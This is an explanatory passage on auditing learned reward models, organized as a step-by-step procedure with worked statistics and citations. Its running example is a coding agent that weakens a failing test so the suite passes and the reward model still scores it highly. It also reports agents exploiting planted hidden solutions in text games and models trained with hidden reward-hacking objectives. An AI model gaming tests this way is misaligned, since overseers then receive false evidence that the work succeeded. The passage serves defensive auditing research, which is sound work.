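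## How would one audit a learned reward step by step?

When no verifier can check an agent's work, an auditor has to examine the learned reward itself. The procedure below combines methods from separate studies, mostly of short answers or small models, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Collect episodes, including the highest-scoring ones the agent can produce.
2. Divide each score among the steps by two unlike methods.
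3. Start with the steps to which both methods give a large share.
4. Write down a hypothesis about what the reward values.
5. Test the hypothesis by editing or rerunning those steps.
6. Train an agent on the reward and check whether it exploits the fault.

### Choosing the episodes

Ordinary episodes can make a reward look sounder than it is. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 prompts, each answered once with the word "AI" and once without it. A reward model biased towards the word preferred the answer containing it in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models passed the test because they more often preferred the answer without it. But in best-of-n sampling, where the reward is used to choose among a model's own answers, all four gave the biased answers higher average scores. Answers containing the word may have tended to have other qualities that these reward models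 score highly.

An auditor therefore needs the episodes that the reward would select. These could include the best-scoring of 16 attempts at each task and episodes from an agent partly trained on the reward. The coding episode with the weakened test would probably be among them, because it scores 0.90.

### Two attributions of the six-step episode

The two methods should work differently, so that they don't produce the same errors. Prefix differences and reruns are one such pair. For the coding agent, steps 1 to 3 stay in place, the closing summary is left out, and the agent stops after step 5.

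| Step | Prefix difference | Fall in score when the step is removed and the rest rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Weakens a failing test | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 5. Reruns the tests; all pass | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both methods give step 5 a large share, so the auditor starts there. But a strict rule of keeping only the steps on which the methods agree would discard the weakened test, so it is safer to keep a second list of steps on which they disagree strongly. If a step changes the outcome a lot but barely moves the score when it happens, the reward model may not have captured its importance. The auditor should also read back from each agreed step to see what produced it.

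Research on reward model internals gives another reason not to rely on one method. When *reward-lens* analysed a pair of answers, the part of the network with the largest attributed contribution was in the last layer, but swapping activity between the two answers had its largest effect in the first layer. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in the other. These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model and measure parts of a network rather than steps of an episode. Attribution took about 10 seconds per pair and the full set of swaps about 30 minutes, so it makes sense to use attribution for a shortlist and intervention to check it.

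### From a suspicious step to a tested hypothesis

The hypothesis should be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. Here, it could be that the reward model gives credit for passing tests even when the transcript shows that the agent weakened them.

Writing such a sentence from the evidence is harder than it looks. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigating agent tools for finding hidden behaviours in language models. One model had learned to hardcode the answers to test cases. An interpretability tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

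Plausible hypotheses often fail when tested. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%.

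If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of hypotheses would pass both tests on a single pair. Requiring them to pass both tests on all of five unrelated episodes would reduce this to about 0.1%.

The earlier scores for the coding episode already provide one such test. Adding the passing output to the unfinished fix raises the score by 0.45, and removing it from the tampered transcript lowers the score by the same amount. The reward model clearly rewards passing tests, as a good one would, but it fails to penalize the tampering. With the passing output in place, adding the weakened test raises the score from 0.80 to 0.85, when it should lower the score sharply.

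That comparison uses an unrealistic transcript in which an unfinished fix passes its tests, so the auditor should repeat it on the honest episode. Suppose that inserting the weakened test there, and updating any output it affects, lowers the score only from 0.92 to 0.91. The auditor should also try inserting a harmless edit of the same length, such as a corrected comment in the test file. If that lowers the score by 0.01 too, the reward model is penalizing the tampering no more than a harmless edit.

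### Checking whether an agent exploits the fault

A confirmed fault may still do no harm, as with the grid-world reward whose agents behaved well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that scores on a fixed set of audited examples cannot determine whether a repair will help, even with a trusted reward for comparison. The proof constructs cases with the same reward, repair and audit data, so every benchmark calculated on those data gives the same result. The cases differ only in the policy that training starts from, yet the repair improves true performance in some and damages it in others. The result also applies to distances such as EPIC and STARC when calculated on the fixed set.

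The last step is therefore to train an agent and count how often it uses the exploit. For the coding reward, a program can record whether each episode changed a test file. If the share of episodes with weakened tests rose from 4% to 60% during training, but stayed at 4% for an agent trained the same way on a repaired reward, that would be strong evidence that the fault matters. If neither agent tampers more by the end of training, the fault may be harmless for this agent on these tasks.

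*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of check into text games. Agents were given a simulated file system containing planted exploits, such as a hidden solution or a bug in the game's source code, and fixed rules recorded the exact action that used one. Each run was a series of three games, and agents used an exploit in 17.2% of runs, averaged over 12 models and four kinds of exploit. Models generally exploited more on harder tasks. In a separate test with longer series of games, a model that had exploited once almost always did so again. An auditor who used only easy, isolated tasks could therefore miss the problem. One limit of the rules is that they count opening the hidden solution as an exploit even if the agent never uses it.

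### How many flagged steps would be false alarms?

The procedure produces a list of steps for someone to review, and most of that list may be wrong. Take an episode of 264 steps with one bad step, like the median episode that Li and colleagues collected for HackBench. Suppose the method has a 73% chance of flagging the bad step, which is the recall of their best monitor, and a 1% chance of flagging each other step. The 263 sound steps produce about 2.6 false flags on average, and the share of flags that are right is

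$$\frac{0.73}{0.73+263\times 0.01}\approx 0.22$$

The 1% false-flag rate is an assumption. The best HackBench monitor had a precision of about 70%, which implies roughly 0.3 false flags in an episode with a single hack, or 0.12% of the sound steps. Every HackBench episode had a bad step. If only one episode in 20 did, about 10% of flags would be correct with a false-flag rate of 0.12%, and 1.4% with a rate of 1%. Steps that a reward model misjudges may also be easier or harder to find than an agent's hacks.

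Requiring two methods to agree helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose each method catches 73% of bad steps and flags 1% of sound ones. If they err independently, both flag 53% of the bad steps and only 0.03 sound steps per episode, so 95% of the shared flags are right. If the second method repeats half of the first one's false flags, 1.3 false flags remain per episode and only 29% of the shared flags are right. In both cases, requiring agreement raises the share of bad steps missed from 27% to 47%.

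### How many episodes would a comparison need?

The matching calculation for whole episodes starts from the 0.02 gap between the honest episode (0.92) and the tampered one (0.90). Suppose this is the true average gap and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.15. A test at 5% significance has a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the real gap. The number of episodes needed in each group is

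$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.15^2}{0.02^2}\approx 880$$

If 4% of episodes involve tampering, an auditor would have to collect about 22,000 episodes to find 880 tampered ones. If the auditor instead edits transcripts to create matched pairs, about 180 pairs are enough when the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8.

The two calculations answer different questions, so they don't show that reviewing three or four flags is better than scoring 1,760 episodes. The step calculation is about how often a flag points to the bad step in one episode, and it can't show whether the reward gives tampered episodes too much on average. The episode calculation is about whether two groups that someone has already sorted differ in average score, which doesn't identify the step responsible.

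The fault is that the gap is only 0.02, so detecting that gap would not expose it. If the designers decide in advance that honest episodes should score at least 0.5 higher, the shortfall is 0.48, and the same formula gives two episodes per group. A careful auditor would use more, since averages from so few are unreliable. Thinking of tampering is the harder part, but once someone suspects it and knows what gap to expect, comparing a few whole episodes exposes this fault.

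### Lessons from planted faults

To test which method does that better, researchers need reward models with known faults. Most work of this kind has planted hidden behaviours in language models that write answers, not in reward models. In one blind exercise described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a language model had a hidden reward-hacking objective.

AuditBench replaced the human teams with an agent so that researchers could repeat the audits. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than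 the best conversational tools. When the agent had to operate the text-completion tool itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair comparison of attribution methods. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given its features. Every investigator saw the same ten decisions and then had to predict others. Some also saw the output of one interpretability tool before predicting. The table covers the models not trained to explain themselves.

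| Extra information | Correct predictions | F1 for naming the inputs that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |

Gradient methods were much better at identifying the right inputs than at helping investigators predict decisions. A test of step attribution should therefore measure both whether it credits the right step and whether reviewers then identify the fault. When models had learned to explain their rules honestly, simply reading the explanation gave 81.8% correct predictions, more than any interpretability tool.

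How researchers plant a fault can also change which tools find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a different method. The original training had damaged the models' ordinary conversation and reasoning. Where retraining restored more of their general ability, one interpretability tool also got better at recovering the hidden rule. In other models, training left traces in internal activity that made the planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

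Their checks would carry over to reward models. The fault should appear when its trigger is present and disappear from matched inputs without the trigger, and the model should otherwise behave like the original. Wang and colleagues also reduce the damage by averaging the weights of the original and altered models:

$$W_q=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{faulty}}$$

Setting q to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the full fault. Values in between could provide weaker versions of the fault to test how small a fault each auditing method can find.

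Models without a planted fault can still have biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. An auditor who reports one of these in a control model has found a real bias. Other reports may be artefacts. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in roughly 25% of sessions, although nobody had planted one. If a single such report in five independent sessions made an audit positive, about 76% of audits would be positive.

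### A fair contest

A matched comparison could start with several copies of one reward model. Researchers would plant a known fault in some copies and train the rest, as controls, on the same data without the fault. They should include faults that a single step can trigger, such as ignoring weakened tests, and faults that no single step can reveal, such as a preference for long episodes, because testing only the first kind would favour step attribution.

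All reviewers would have the same amount of time and the same transcripts with their total scores. They wouldn't know which reward models were faulty. Any other information they received would depend on their group.

| Group | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Step attribution | Highlighted steps with their credits |
| Random steps | The same number of highlighted steps, chosen at random, with credits that look equally plausible |
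| Whole-episode comparison | Scores and rankings for additional episodes, including matched pairs |
| Plain reading | Nothing |

The random group would show whether highlighting helps only because it makes reviewers read some steps closely. Wehner and colleagues included a similar baseline when they compared searched alternatives with random ones. Plain reading would show whether reviewers need any of these aids. The matching could follow *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares two monitors that use the same language model, instructions and samples, but only one is given the reward's score.

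The groups should also have equal computation. If a reward model needs a separate pass for every prefix, attributing one 264-step episode takes about as much computation as scoring well over a hundred complete episodes. The whole-episode group should be able to use that much computation on extra episodes it chooses.

A reviewer succeeds by naming the planted fault specifically enough for someone else to test it. If a reviewer names something else, the researchers should edit transcripts to test the claim on both the faulty model and its control. A bias that appears in both models is a real fault they share, so only claims that fail the test would count as false alarms.

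Detection rates can be compared only at the same false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every fault. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 2% of clean episodes. One of its two tests had only 187 such episodes, so fewer than four of them determined the threshold. The study also found that monitors seemed to catch one group of models more easily than another, but the difference mostly disappeared on tasks that every model had hacked. This is a good reason to give every group of reviewers the same material.

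The contest would need about 95 audits of faulty models per group, or 380 across all four groups, to distinguish a 60% detection rate from a 40% one with the same significance and power as before. Audits of clean models would add to this total, and repeated audits of one model would count for less than audits of different models because they share that model's peculiarities. At two hours each, the 380 audits alone would take 760 hours. Language models could do most of the audits, and people could repeat a sample to check that the results also hold for human reviewers.

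Before the contest, the researchers should also train an agent on each faulty reward and record how much true performance it loses. They could then report separately how often each method finds the faults that agents exploit.
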